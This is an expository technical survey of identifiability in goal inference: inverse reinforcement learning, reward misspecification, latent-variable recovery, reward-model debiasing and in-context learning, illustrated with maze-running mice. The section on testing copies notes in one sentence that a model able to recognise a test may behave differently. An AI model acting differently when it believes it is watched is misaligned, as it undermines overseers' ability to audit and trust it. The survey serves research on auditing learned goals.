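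Many of these results assume a finite list of states, which excludes a robot with a continuously varying position and speed. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend reward identifiability to very general spaces of states and actions. They also show that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the expert provides $n$ demonstrations, the squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, so four times as many demonstrations halve the error.

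This guarantee's error measure gives more importance to combinations of weights that strongly affect the fit to the demonstrations. If the features "at the cheese" and "in the corner" always coincide, the measure ignores errors in how the total weight is divided between them.

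## Inferring the goals of trained agents

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can recover a reward function, up to harmless changes, if the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Nobody knows this for a trained network, whose behaviour may not match any standard model of planning.

A good fit is weak evidence that the assumed model is right. Cao and colleagues' formula gives a reward function for any policy that takes every action with positive probability, so it would give one even for a network with random weights. Fitting a single reward function to behaviour in several environments is a better check, because it can fail. A failure would show that some assumption is wrong, but not which one.

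| Assumption | How a trained mouse could violate it | What an observer could wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| Known planning method | It looks only three moves ahead | It doesn't value cheese that is farther away |
| Near-optimal behaviour | It often turns right by mistake | It likes right-hand corridors |
| Correct beliefs | It acts as if an open door were locked | It dislikes the room behind the door |
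| Fixed reward over known states | It seeks whatever is bright in the green channel, which the observer hasn't listed | It seeks yellow lines |

### Separating the planner from the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why attempts to infer an agent's planning method and reward function together fail. They define a planner $p$ as a function that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy. Their observer already knows the agent's whole policy $\pi$ and looks for pairs $(p, R)$ with $p(R)=\pi$.

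Suppose a mouse always takes a shortest route to the corner. At least three pairs explain this.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Rational: maximizes its return | 1 for reaching the corner |
| Anti-rational: minimizes its return | −1 for reaching the corner |
| Indifferent: follows the hard-wired rule "go to the corner" | 0 everywhere |

The three pairs predict the same moves in every maze, so changing the walls or moving the cheese can't distinguish them. This makes the problem worse than the experimental unidentifiability that Amin and Singh described, which an observer can reduce by choosing new environments. The indifferent planner would fit any reward function, including one for reaching the cheese.

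Preferring the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits an agent's policy does little to identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Suppose the simplest pair that fits takes 1,000 bits. A program can run that planner on that reward function to obtain the policy, then wrap the policy in an indifferent planner, which follows it whatever the reward. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, this hard-wired explanation takes at most 1,020. A few extra instructions can also produce a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whichever action the policy chooses. Negating both the planner and the reward function also adds only a few bits, so simplicity barely distinguishes a goal from its opposite.

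These results show that the degenerate explanations are close to the simplest, but not that the true one is much more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the second claim separately, as a conjecture about people. A realistic account of a person has to include the size of every bias, including the fact that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If such an account took 5,000 bits, choosing the simplest explanation would mean rejecting it in favour of the hard-wired one. The whole argument also depends on the choice of programming language, since some contrived language could give the true pair the shortest description.

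The conjecture is less convincing for a nearly optimal mouse. "Plans perfectly and wants the corner" may itself be the 1,000-bit explanation, in which case simplicity would slightly favour it. Large networks probably lie in between, because their mistakes can be as irregular as people's.

How much the ambiguity matters also depends on the observer's purpose. Someone who wants to help the mouse needs to know whether it likes or hates the corner. Someone who only wants to predict its moves could use any of the three pairs if they knew the whole policy. In practice, though, an observer sees the mouse in only a few mazes and has to extrapolate. The rational explanation predicts that the mouse will open a door to get to the corner, even if no earlier maze had doors, while a hard-wired list of the moves seen so far predicts nothing about new mazes.

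### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People constantly infer what others want, and they often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because observation alone can't supply them. One such assumption, that an agent does better than chance at getting what it wants, rules out the anti-rational mouse.

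Another approach is to learn the planner from cases in which the observer already knows the reward function, then use that planner to infer unknown reward functions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that in 2019 Shah and others tried learning the planner and the reward in two separate steps and met significant practical difficulties. Developers could produce plenty of training cases by training networks on known rewards. But a network trained to reach cheese may have learned to seek corners, so developers who treated the training reward as the network's goal would be assuming what they wanted to find out.

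An observer can also look inside the agent. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want to win money, or to flatter her opponent Bob by letting him win. One possible program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's confident behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call in this hand, but reading the code shows which goal Alice has. This works only if the variable named "chance of winning" represents that chance. A trained network has no such labels, so the observer would first have to work out what its internal quantities mean.

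### Errors in the assumed planner

Most IRL methods avoid the problem by assuming a particular planner, usually an optimal agent, an entropy-regularized agent, or a Boltzmann-rational agent, which favours actions with higher optimal long-term value but sometimes takes others. None of these describes people accurately. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how wrong the assumed planner can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

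Let $f$ be the planner that the observer assumes and $g$ the one that the agent actually has. The central condition in their definition is that $f$ tolerates $g$ to within $\epsilon$ if

$$f(R_1)=g(R_2)\ \Rightarrow\ d(R_1,R_2)\le\epsilon$$

for all reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$. In words, whenever the true reward $R_2$ produces behaviour that the observer would attribute to $R_1$, the two rewards must be close. The distance $d$ first removes harmless differences such as potential shaping and scale. It is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if, after this adjustment, they are exact opposites. An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), could say only whether two rewards were equivalent, which made no distinction between small errors and large ones.

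Some of the observer's mistaken assumptions are harmless. For example, if the observer assumes that an entropy-regularized agent puts twice as much weight on randomness as it does, the inferred rewards double, but the ranking of policies stays the same. However, Skalse and Abate find that even a slightly wrong discount factor or transition probability can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

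Potential shaping shows how this can happen. Suppose the mouse has a discount factor of 0.99 and the observer assumes 0.98. With the observer's value, shaping by any potential $\Phi$ leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, so the inferred reward may contain any amount of it. But the added term is

$$0.98\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=\big[0.99\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big]-0.01\,\Phi(s')$$

The part in brackets doesn't change the optimal policy at the true discount factor, but the remainder can. If the potential is −100 in the corner and 0 elsewhere, the remainder adds a reward of 1 for every step that ends in the corner. A mouse that arrives in six steps and stays there gets a total discounted reward of about 95 from this term, compared with 0.914 for reaching cheese ten steps away. A policy trained on the inferred reward could therefore send the mouse to the corner, even though the observed mouse went to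 the cheese.

An algorithm that preferred small potentials would make a much smaller error, so the result describes a possible error rather than a typical one. Developers also know the discount factor they used in training, but a different one may best describe what the network learned. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and others, who confirmed that wrong planner models can cause large errors and found that more accurate models reduce them.

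### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

Bellot and colleagues study the opposite case, in which the observer knows the agent's utility function but not its beliefs. They assume the agent is grounded, meaning its beliefs about the effects of each decision match the real effects in the training environment. The observer has seen the results of every possible decision in that environment and wants to predict what the agent will do after something in it changes.

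An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. To rule out a decision, the observer has to show that some alternative looks better to the agent under every set of beliefs that fits the data.

In one example, an AI system whose goal is for patients to recover chooses between two treatments. Recovery also depends on blood pressure $Z$, which is either 0 or 1.

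| Patients | Recover with treatment 0 | Recover with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $Z=1$ (40%) | Half | All |
| $Z=0$ (60%) | A third | A third |

Now suppose that every patient also takes a drug that sets $Z$ to 1. Patients whose blood pressure the drug has changed may respond differently from those who already had $Z=1$, and the system may have any belief about them. So it might not choose Treatment 1, even though that treatment did at least as well in both groups.

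The drug changes nothing for the 40% who already had $Z=1$. Treatment 1 therefore cures at least 40% of all patients, and treatment 0 at least 20%. The system could believe that each treatment cures anywhere from none to all of the other 60%, so the recovery rate is between 0.4 and 1 for treatment 1, and between 0.2 and 0.8 for treatment 0. In the worst case, the system's preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is $0.4-0.8=-0.4$, and its preference for treatment 0 over treatment 1 is $0.2-1=-0.8$. Both numbers are negative, so the observer can't rule out either decision.

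Theorem 1 states the general condition. When the agent has no other information about the patient and the outcome $Y$ is 0 or 1, an observer can rule out decision $d^*$ after an intervention that sets $Z=z$ if and only if some other decision $d$ satisfies

$$P_d(Y=1,\,Z=z)>P_{d^*}(Y=1,\,Z=z)+1-P_{d^*}(Z=z)$$

The left side is the lowest success rate that the agent could expect from $d$, and the right side is the highest it could expect from $d^*$. If the recovery rates in each group stayed the same but more than two thirds of the patients had $Z=1$ in training, the observer could rule out treatment 0. If $Z=z$ never occurred in training, the condition would become $0>1$, and the observer could learn nothing from the agent's behaviour. Someone who has only watched a mouse with the cheese in the corner is in this position. Knowing only that something about $Z$ will change, and not how, is just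 as uninformative.

Bellot and colleagues then relax their assumptions. The table gives lower bounds on the preferences, except in the second row, which gives an estimate. A value of −1 means that the data provide no information about the preference.

| Assumption | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded beliefs, $Z$ set to 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Beliefs off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
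| The system pursues a proxy for recovery | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| $Z$ not set by a drug, but equal to 1 for 90% of a new population | −0.55 | −1 |

The third row assumes what they call approximate inner alignment. The system uses its own measure of health, and the observer assumes only that it counts at least 90% of the recoveries among patients with $Z=1$ as successes. The lower bound on its preference for decision $d$ is $0.9\times P_d(Y=1,Z=1)-1$, which gives $0.9\times0.4-1=-0.64$ for treatment 1. The bound can never be positive, so the assumption is too weak to rule out any decision, whatever the data. The observer would also need to limit how often the system counts a failed treatment as a success.

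Observing behaviour in several environments also tightens the bounds, as does knowing part of the causal structure. If the system detects only utility differences above some threshold, the observer can't rule anything out unless the guaranteed advantage exceeds that threshold.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

IRL infers a goal for an agent even if the agent hardly pursues any. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how much better an observer can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming it has a given goal than by guessing at random.

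Their measure allows for agents of any competence. For a utility function $U$ and each level of expected utility that some policy can reach, it takes the most random policy that reaches that level. These policies form a set $\Pi_U$. The goal-directedness of the observed policy $\pi$ is the score of the best predictor in this set:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{D}\big(\log\pi'(D\mid \text{inputs})-\log\tfrac1{k_D}\big)\Big]$$

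where the sum is over the agent's decisions $D$, each with $k_D$ options.

In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores $0.8\log0.8+0.2\log0.2+\log2\approx0.19$. A mouse that always goes towards it scores $\log2\approx0.69$, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. The score measures how strongly each choice, on average, supports "it seeks cheese" over "it moves at random". Ten independent choices by the 80% mouse would typically be about seven times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second.

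The same calculation can distinguish between two goals. If the corner is always on the left and the mouse always goes left, the mouse scores 0.69 for seeking the corner and 0 for seeking the cheese. If the cheese were always on the left as well, the mouse would score 0.69 for both.

A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19 for seeking it, because the set $\Pi_U$ includes policies that do worse than chance. MacDermott and colleagues point out that making the score negative for such policies would fix this. That amounts to the normative assumption that agents do better than chance at what they want. The measure also doesn't distinguish planning from a hard-wired rule, and it depends on which utility functions the observer allows. If these included a reward for each move the mouse makes, every mouse with fixed habits would get the maximum score. Allowing only utility functions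 that depend on outcomes, such as getting the cheese, avoids this.

### Recovering rewards from language models

Researchers have also begun to apply IRL to language models. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), by Joselowitz and colleagues, uses it to reconstruct the reward functions implicit in the models' behaviour. *Learning from Failures* (2025), by Patel, Bou and colleagues, extends this work with a method that focuses on difficult examples.

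The researchers started with small models of 135 million to 410 million parameters and used reinforcement learning to make them produce less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward. Because they knew the training reward, they could check how well inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) recovered it. For each prompt, they collected one response from the original model and one from the retrained model, which gave 20,000 pairs per model family. They then trained a reward model to score the retrained model's response higher. Their method also gives a second component extra training on "failures", the pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

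About 6% of responses were toxic from a fresh model trained on the recovered reward, compared with about 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward. Other results are less clear. The table compares versions of the method on the 410-million-parameter model. The F1 score measures how well the recovered reward classifies responses, with 1 being perfect. The distance measures how far the recovered reward is from the true reward, on a scale from 0 to 2.

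| Method | F1 score | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum-entropy IRL | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| With failures, using true toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| With failures, without labels | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The version without labels classified responses best but ended up farthest from the true reward. Patel and colleagues write that it came closest, but their figures contradict this. This version also matters most for auditing, because someone who already had labels for the true objective would have less need to infer it.

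They also prove that their method reduces the set of reward functions that fit the data, because it requires a wider gap between the scores in difficult pairs. But for linear reward functions of unlimited size, the theorem removes only some scales and none of the competing goals. Multiplying all the rewards by ten makes every gap ten times wider, so any reward function that ranks all the pairs correctly can meet the stricter requirement if it is scaled up enough.

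The experiment treats each response as a single decision, which avoids errors about discount factors and transitions but leaves out planning over many steps. It also assumes that the retrained model's responses are the preferred ones, so the recovered reward describes what the retraining changed rather than everything the model might pursue. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their data cover only toxicity and that they have not tested models with more than 70 billion parameters.

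### Testing copies

Trained models are much better subjects for IRL than human experts, because a developer can copy a model, put each copy in a different maze, and start them all from the same state, so that no test affects another. This comes close to the favourable case in which an observer chooses the environments.

A developer can also often read a network's action probabilities directly. In the earlier two-state example, one reading would replace the roughly 2,400 choices that an observer needed.

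Developers can also use copies of an agent to test the assumptions about planning. A developer can place cheese three steps away in one maze and four in another to find out whether a mouse looks only three moves ahead. The developer can remove a door to find out whether the mouse avoids a room because it believes the door is locked. Such tests can show that a particular model of the planner is wrong, though some hard-wired rule will always fit the results. They also rely on the copies behaving as the model would in deployment, and a model that can recognise a test may behave differently.

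## Recovering latent variables from data

An observer inferring a goal usually starts from a list of things the goal could be about, such as the mouse's square, the cheese or the colour yellow. A trained network has to form its own variables from pixels or text, without such a list. If the data don't determine those variables, the data also don't determine a goal stated in terms of them.

Latent variables are the unobserved quantities that generate the data. Suppose a program draws pictures of cheese. For each picture, it samples a size $z_1$ and a yellowness $z_2$ independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and a rendering function turns them into pixels. The learner observes only the pictures.

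### The rotation example

Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

$$y_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad y_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}$$

The variables $y_1$ and $y_2$ each have variance $\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1$, and their covariance is $\tfrac12(1-1)=0$. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance means independence, so $(y_1,y_2)$ has the same distribution as $(z_1,z_2)$. A second program could draw $y_1$ and $y_2$, rotate them back and render the picture. Its pictures would have the same distribution as the first program's, so no number of pictures could show which program made them.

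The goal "increase the first variable" means "make the cheese larger" in the first description and "increase $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$" in the second. An agent with the first goal would refuse a cheese that was one unit smaller but two units yellower, while an agent with the second would accept it because $y_1$ would rise by about 0.71.

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) uses a rotation of this kind to show why a model can fit the data perfectly without recovering the latent variables. The paper proves that this problem affects every model whose latent variables have a single fixed distribution.

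### What observation alone cannot recover

Independent component analysis (ICA) can recover independent latent variables from mixtures of them if the mixing is linear and the variables aren't Gaussian. For example, two independent uniform variables fill a square. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which an extreme value of one variable limits the other, so the rotated variables are no longer independent.

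Nonlinear ICA allows the mixing to be any invertible function, which removes the guarantee. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) attribute this classical negative result to Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999). They add a theorem about disentangled representations, in which changing one true variable changes only one learned variable. For any set of two or more independent continuous latent variables, infinitely many invertible transformations preserve the joint distribution but make every new variable depend on every old one.

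For two uniform variables, such a transformation converts each value to the Gaussian value at the same percentile, rotates the pair by 45 degrees and converts back. The point (0.9, 0.5) becomes about (0.82, 0.18). The new variables are again independent and uniform, so a learner can't determine from the final data alone which pair is the original.

The theorem covers arbitrary data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem ignores any structure real data may have, and that some models may naturally converge to the true variables. To look for such models, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders (VAEs), networks that compress each observation into a few latent variables and then reconstruct it. They used six methods designed to disentangle those variables, on seven datasets whose true variables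 they knew.

The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. The researchers found no reliable way to recognize a good run without knowing the true variables. Settings chosen using one dataset and one score did at least as well as a randomly chosen model only 54.9% of the time when tested on a different dataset with a different score.

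### Labels that restore identifiability

Khemakhem and colleagues prove that an additional observed variable $u$, such as a class label or the time of each observation, can make the latent variables identifiable. The latent variables must be independent for each value of $u$, and their distributions must change with $u$.

Suppose each picture is labeled with the dairy that made the cheese. Size and yellowness both have variance 1 at the first dairy, but at the second, size has variance 4 and yellowness still has variance 1. The covariance of $y_1$ and $y_2$ at the second dairy is $\tfrac12(1-4)=-1.5$, so the rotated variables are not independent there, and a model that assumes independence within each dairy rules them out.

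Two dairies are enough to rule out this rotation, but the theorem requires more because it also rules out every nonlinear alternative. For $n$ latent variables whose distributions each have $k$ adjustable parameters, it requires $nk+1$ values of $u$ that change the parameters in sufficiently different ways. With two latent variables, that means three dairies if only the variances change and five if the means change as well.

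How well the variables can be recovered depends on what changes between the dairies. If the second dairy makes larger cheeses on average but the variances stay the same, the rotated variables remain independent at both dairies. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that when only the means of Gaussian variables change, no number of labels removes this ambiguity. In most other cases, they recover the variables up to their order and a separate transformation of each one.

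They describe these remaining transformations as often inconsequential, but one of them could reverse a goal. If the variables are mean-zero Gaussians, $-z_1$ has the same distribution as $z_1$, so "increase the first variable" could mean either "make the cheese larger" or "make the cheese smaller". Comparing the rewards for a large cheese and a small one of the same colour could settle which is meant.

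The guarantee for their VAE also assumes unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible model and an optimizer that finds the global maximum, as *I Don't Need u* (2021) notes. In a simulation with five latent variables and 40 labels, the average correlation between true and recovered variables was above 0.95, while three VAEs without labels failed to recover the variables. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that the theorem also covered discrete data, which would include text, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof.

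### Interventions on latent variables

Causal representation learning tries to recover both the latent variables and the causal relations between them, so it can't assume that the variables are independent. Ahuja and colleagues (2023) studied the use of interventions for this purpose. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Squires and colleagues (2023) and by von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) that relies on data from several distributions.

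The linear case shows how interventions help. Suppose the observations are an invertible linear mixture of the latent variables, and an experimenter fixes the cheese's size while its yellowness still varies. The only linear combination of the observations that stays constant is then the size, up to scaling. Both rotated variables still vary, so neither can be the one the experimenter fixed.

If a separate experiment fixes each latent variable, the learner recovers them all up to order, scale and sign, provided it knows that each experiment fixed exactly one variable. If the mixing is nonlinear, it can at best recover each variable up to an invertible function of itself, because any function of a variable is constant when that variable is.

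### Representations in trained networks

Many trained networks, including language models, choose an output $y$ for an input $x$ by comparing two vectors, an embedding $f(x)$ and an unembedding $g(y)$:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

Doubling the first coordinate of every embedding in a model and halving that of every unembedding leaves all the model's probabilities the same. Roeder and colleagues showed in 2021 that only linear changes to the embeddings can preserve the probabilities, under a diversity condition that the embeddings, and the differences between unembeddings, each span the whole space. If two such models have embeddings of the same dimension and give identical probabilities for every input, some invertible matrix converts one model's embeddings into the other's.

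This is weaker than recovering separate variables, since the matrix could be a rotation. But it still identifies linear features. If a weighted sum of the first model's coordinates measures the size of the cheese, some weighted sum of the second model's coordinates gives the same value for every input.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to models that have vectors of different lengths or fail the diversity condition. Suppose the embeddings have three coordinates but the unembeddings differ only in the first two. The third coordinate never affects the prediction, so two models with identical outputs could use it completely differently. Only the parts of the embeddings that influence the output must match up to a linear transformation.

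Marconato and colleagues prove a consequence for linear probes, which predict a property of a text from a weighted sum of its embedding's coordinates. For example, a probe might reproduce the probabilities of "yes" and "no" that a model would give if the text were followed by "Is the text written in English?" If the property lies in the part of the embedding that affects predictions, either all models with the same output distribution have a linear probe for it or none do.

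They caution that real models may lack the capacity to represent the distribution of their training data exactly. Two well-trained models would then have similar outputs, but not identical ones. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models' outputs can be arbitrarily small while their embeddings remain far from being linear transformations of each other.

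A confident model's representation depends partly on how it ranks very unlikely answers. Suppose two image classifiers both give "cat" a probability of 0.999. The first gives "dog" 0.0009 and "spaceship" 0.0001, and the second reverses these. The divergence between their predictions is only about 0.0025 bits, but the first model places cats nearer to dogs and the second nearer to spaceships.

Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of models in which the labels had different neighbours, then lengthened the unembeddings to make both models more confident. The divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the linear correlation between the two sets of embeddings stayed at or below 0.001, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match.

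They also found two image classifiers with nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, whose embeddings had a correlation of only 0.55. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other between cars and horses. This illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test the theorem, because the divergence between the two models, about 1.1, isn't small.

A stricter distance, which compares the log-probabilities of unlikely labels as well as likely ones, limits how dissimilar the embeddings can be. If the distance is at most $\epsilon$ and the embeddings have $M$ coordinates, their dissimilarity is at most $2M\epsilon$, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the two image classifiers, $M=2$ and the distance was about 1.55, so the bound was 6.2, which is uninformative because dissimilarity can't exceed 1. In simulations, wider networks learned more similar representations, which suggests that inductive bias may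 make representations similar even when the theorem doesn't guarantee it. All these results concern only the final layer.

### Separating intended from spurious features in reward models

Reward models often learn to favour features that merely accompany good answers, such as length or agreement with the user. Ng and colleagues seek a method guaranteed to remove these features. They assume that an invertible function generates each text from two groups of latent variables. The spurious variables depend on an observed quantity $S$, such as length, and the others are independent of $S$.

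Ng and colleagues' first theorem shows that the second group can be recovered as a block, up to an invertible transformation. A reward model trained only on that block can't use the spurious variables. The theorem assumes that the probability of every event involving the spurious variables differs between at least two values of $S$, and they say that two values can be enough.

This assumption is much stronger than it looks. Suppose a spurious variable is Gaussian with variance 1, and its mean is 0 for short answers and 1 for long ones. It lies between 0 and 1 with probability 0.34 in both cases, so the assumption fails even though length affects the variable. Any two continuous distributions assign the same probability to some event of this kind, so two values of $S$ can't satisfy the assumption as written. Text is also discrete, so no invertible function can map continuous variables to it.

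A second theorem doesn't need $S$. It uses several human raters, whose rewards are each a linear function of some of the latent variables, and recovers the variables that all the raters use. If one rater responds to variables 1 to 4 and another to variables 3 to 5, the shared ones are 3 and 4. These are the intended variables only if every rater cares about all of the intended variables and no spurious variable influences every rater. If all the raters prefer longer answers, the method counts length as an intended variable.

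Ng and colleagues tested only the method that uses $S$. In one test, the phrase "Yes, you are right." usually accompanied the preferred answer in training but became a less reliable sign in testing. In another, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size, and the researchers then weakened or reversed this link. The table gives the lowest accuracy across all test conditions.

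| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Colour and size |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues' method | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Standard | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| With a penalty for depending on the spurious feature | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The method did best in both tests, but separating the variables may not be the main reason. In the shoe-review test, a reward model trained on all the latent variables, including the spurious ones, still reached 0.55. Discarding the spurious variables had a clearer effect on a separate measure of bias, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15.

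In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split a language model's embedding into a "causal" part, which alone determines the reward, and a "non-causal" part, without requiring a list of spurious features. A decoder must be able to reconstruct the embedding from the two parts together, and a penalty limits how much information each part carries. An adversary tries to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, and training changes the embedding to make the adversary fail.

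The method assumes a causal graph, but its training objective doesn't identify causes. If people in the training data usually prefer longer answers, length helps predict their preferences. The adversary then trains the non-causal part to discard length, and the reward objective trains the causal part to encode it.

The test results were nevertheless good. Yang and colleagues added a stock opening phrase to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. On test data from the same source, with the phrase added equally often to both kinds of answer, their model was 1.7 percentage points less accurate than a version trained on clean data. By the same comparison, a standard reward model lost 11.4 points, and an earlier method that limits information without splitting the embedding lost 4.0. Much of the improvement could therefore come from limiting information.

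Without the added phrase, their model averaged 85.6% on mathematics problems from new sources, compared with 83.0% for the next best model. The standard model did slightly better on three of the thirteen mathematics and dialogue benchmarks.

Both methods are meant to correct the reward, so they address misspecification. A language model trained on a perfectly corrected reward could still learn a proxy goal.

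### From variables to goals

Identifying the latent variables doesn't determine which of them a learned goal will depend on. Suppose a network has recovered the size and yellowness of cheese exactly, and earns reward for choosing the better of two cheeses. If the better cheese is always both larger and yellower, "choose the larger", "choose the yellower" and "choose the one with the larger $y_1$" all earn full reward. Brown and Young trained agents that faced a similar choice between colour and shape. The agents' preferences depended on their training history and on how easily the network learned each feature.

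The theorems also require a model to fit the distribution of its data, whereas a reinforcement learner only needs features that help it earn reward. An agent rewarded for finding yellow lines can rely on the green channel of the image without representing "yellow" or "line". Even an accurately recovered variable may not match a concept that people use.

Identified variables would still help an observer design tests. If size and yellowness are separate variables in the network's representation, the observer can test the network with a large pale cheese and a small yellow one. If the observer had recovered only $y_1$ and $y_2$, changing either one alone would always change both size and yellowness.

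## Ambiguous tasks in in-context learning

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. The identification problem arises again each time someone uses the model this way. The examples are the data, and when several tasks fit them equally well, the model's preference among those tasks comes from pretraining, its initial training on a large body of text.

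In an example from *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman et al., 2023), a prompt contains positive film reviews labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labelled 0. These labels fit both sorting by sentiment and sorting by topic, so both tasks belong to the version space. The two tasks give different labels to a positive restaurant review, 1 by sentiment and 0 by topic.

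### Prior and posterior

Bayes' rule shows how examples should change the odds between two tasks:

$$\frac{P(\text{topic}\mid\text{examples})}{P(\text{sentiment}\mid\text{examples})}=\frac{P(\text{topic})}{P(\text{sentiment})}\times\frac{P(\text{examples}\mid\text{topic})}{P(\text{examples}\mid\text{sentiment})}$$

Suppose the user wants the model to classify by topic, but the model starts with a probability of 20% for topic and 80% for sentiment. Both tasks predict every label in the prompt equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior probability of topic is still 20%.

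Now the user adds a negative film review labelled 1. If the model assigns each label a 10% chance of being wrong, this label has a probability of 0.9 under topic and 0.1 under sentiment. The example is nine times as likely under topic, the intended task, so the odds of topic rise from 0.25 to 2.25, a probability of about 69%. A second such example raises it to about 95%. With a prior of only 0.1% for topic, it would take four such examples to make topic more likely than sentiment.

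### Where the prior comes from

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that pretraining gives a model such a prior. In their theory, each pretraining document has a hidden concept $\theta$, such as "encyclopedia biography", which determines how likely one word is to follow another. A model that predicts the next word well must infer the concept from the text so far. Given a prompt that lists people and their nationalities, it does the same, and its prediction is an average over concepts:

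$$p(y\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(y\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\,p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})\,d\theta$$

The difficulty is that prompts don't resemble pretraining text. A biography usually goes from a nationality to an occupation, whereas the prompt jumps from "German" to the next person's name. Such jumps are improbable under the right concept, $\theta^*$, and could make a wrong one look better. Xie and colleagues therefore require that, for every rival $\theta$,

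$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}KL_j(\theta^*\|\theta)>\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The left side is the average evidence against the rival from the $k$ tokens of one example, measured in natural logarithms. The right side is an upper bound on how much the unnatural start of each example and the separator between examples can mislead the model. If the left side is 2 and the right side is 1.5, each example contributes at least 0.5 on average, and twenty examples multiply the odds against the rival by about $e^{10}$, or 22,000. If the inequality and some regularity assumptions hold, the predictions become optimal as the number of examples grows without limit.

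Xie and colleagues prove under further assumptions that, even if some rival concepts fail the condition, the extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/k$, because concepts that are hard to tell apart lead to similar predictions. But this result covers only test cases drawn in the same way as the examples, and the predictions can differ on other cases. For example, classifying by sentiment and classifying by topic give the same labels for positive film reviews but opposite labels for positive restaurant reviews.

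They tested the theory on small networks trained on artificial documents with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but the networks failed on concepts missing from pretraining. Networks that fit the pretraining data about equally well could still differ in how well they learned in context. In one setting, a 16-layer transformer had a validation loss of 1.33 and answered 85% of the prompts correctly, while an LSTM, an older kind of network, had a loss of 1.35 and answered 96% correctly.

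### How many examples a guarantee needs

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, prove a guarantee for a finite number of examples. They assume that pretraining text is a mixture of tasks, each with at least some minimum probability, and that successive examples are nearly independent within a task. They also assume that every token always has a probability above $c_2$. One of their requirements on the number of examples is

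$$k>\frac{16\,T^2\log(1/\delta)\,\log^2(1/c_2)}{KL^2}$$

where $T$ is the length of an example, $\delta$ the permitted probability of failure and $KL$ the divergence between the right task and a rival. With $T=100$, $\delta=0.05$, $c_2=0.001$ and a divergence of 100, this gives about 2,300 examples. Yet a divergence of 100 means that a single example typically favours the right task by a factor of $e^{100}$, so an ideal learner would usually need only one. The bound shows that the number grows manageably, but it is far too loose to predict how many examples a prompt needs.

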